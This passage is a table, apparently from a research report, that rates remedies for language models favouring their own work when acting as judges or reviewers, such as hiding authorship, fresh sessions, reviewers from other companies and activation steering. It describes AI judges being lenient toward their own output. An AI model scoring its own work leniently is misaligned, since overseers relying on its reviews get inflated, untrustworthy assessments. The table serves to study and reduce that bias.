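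The ratings below refer to how well each remedy works on language models, not on people:

| Remedy | Cause it addresses | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out authorship labels | Being told who wrote the work | Strong for subjective scores, weak for checkable work |
| Replacing words or restyling code | Recognising one's own style | Moderate, with small gains for most judges; heavy paraphrasing backfired |
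| Fresh session | Seeing the work in one's own turn | Strong for scoring patches, weak for finding planted errors |
| Separate, tuned critic | Leniency towards one's own work | Weak, because no experiment isolated the critic |
| Reviewer from another company | Shared blind spots | Moderate for finding more errors, but it may reflect a better reviewer |
| Considering the opposite | Holding on to a first idea | Moderate in a guessing game, untested on a model's own proposals |
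| Training on balanced examples | Favouring a chosen option | Moderate, from one study of four models |
| Steering internal activity | Self-preference, whatever its source | Weak, because it also reversed many correct choices |
| Panel of different models | One judge's partiality | Weak for self-preference; shared errors limit the gain in accuracy |
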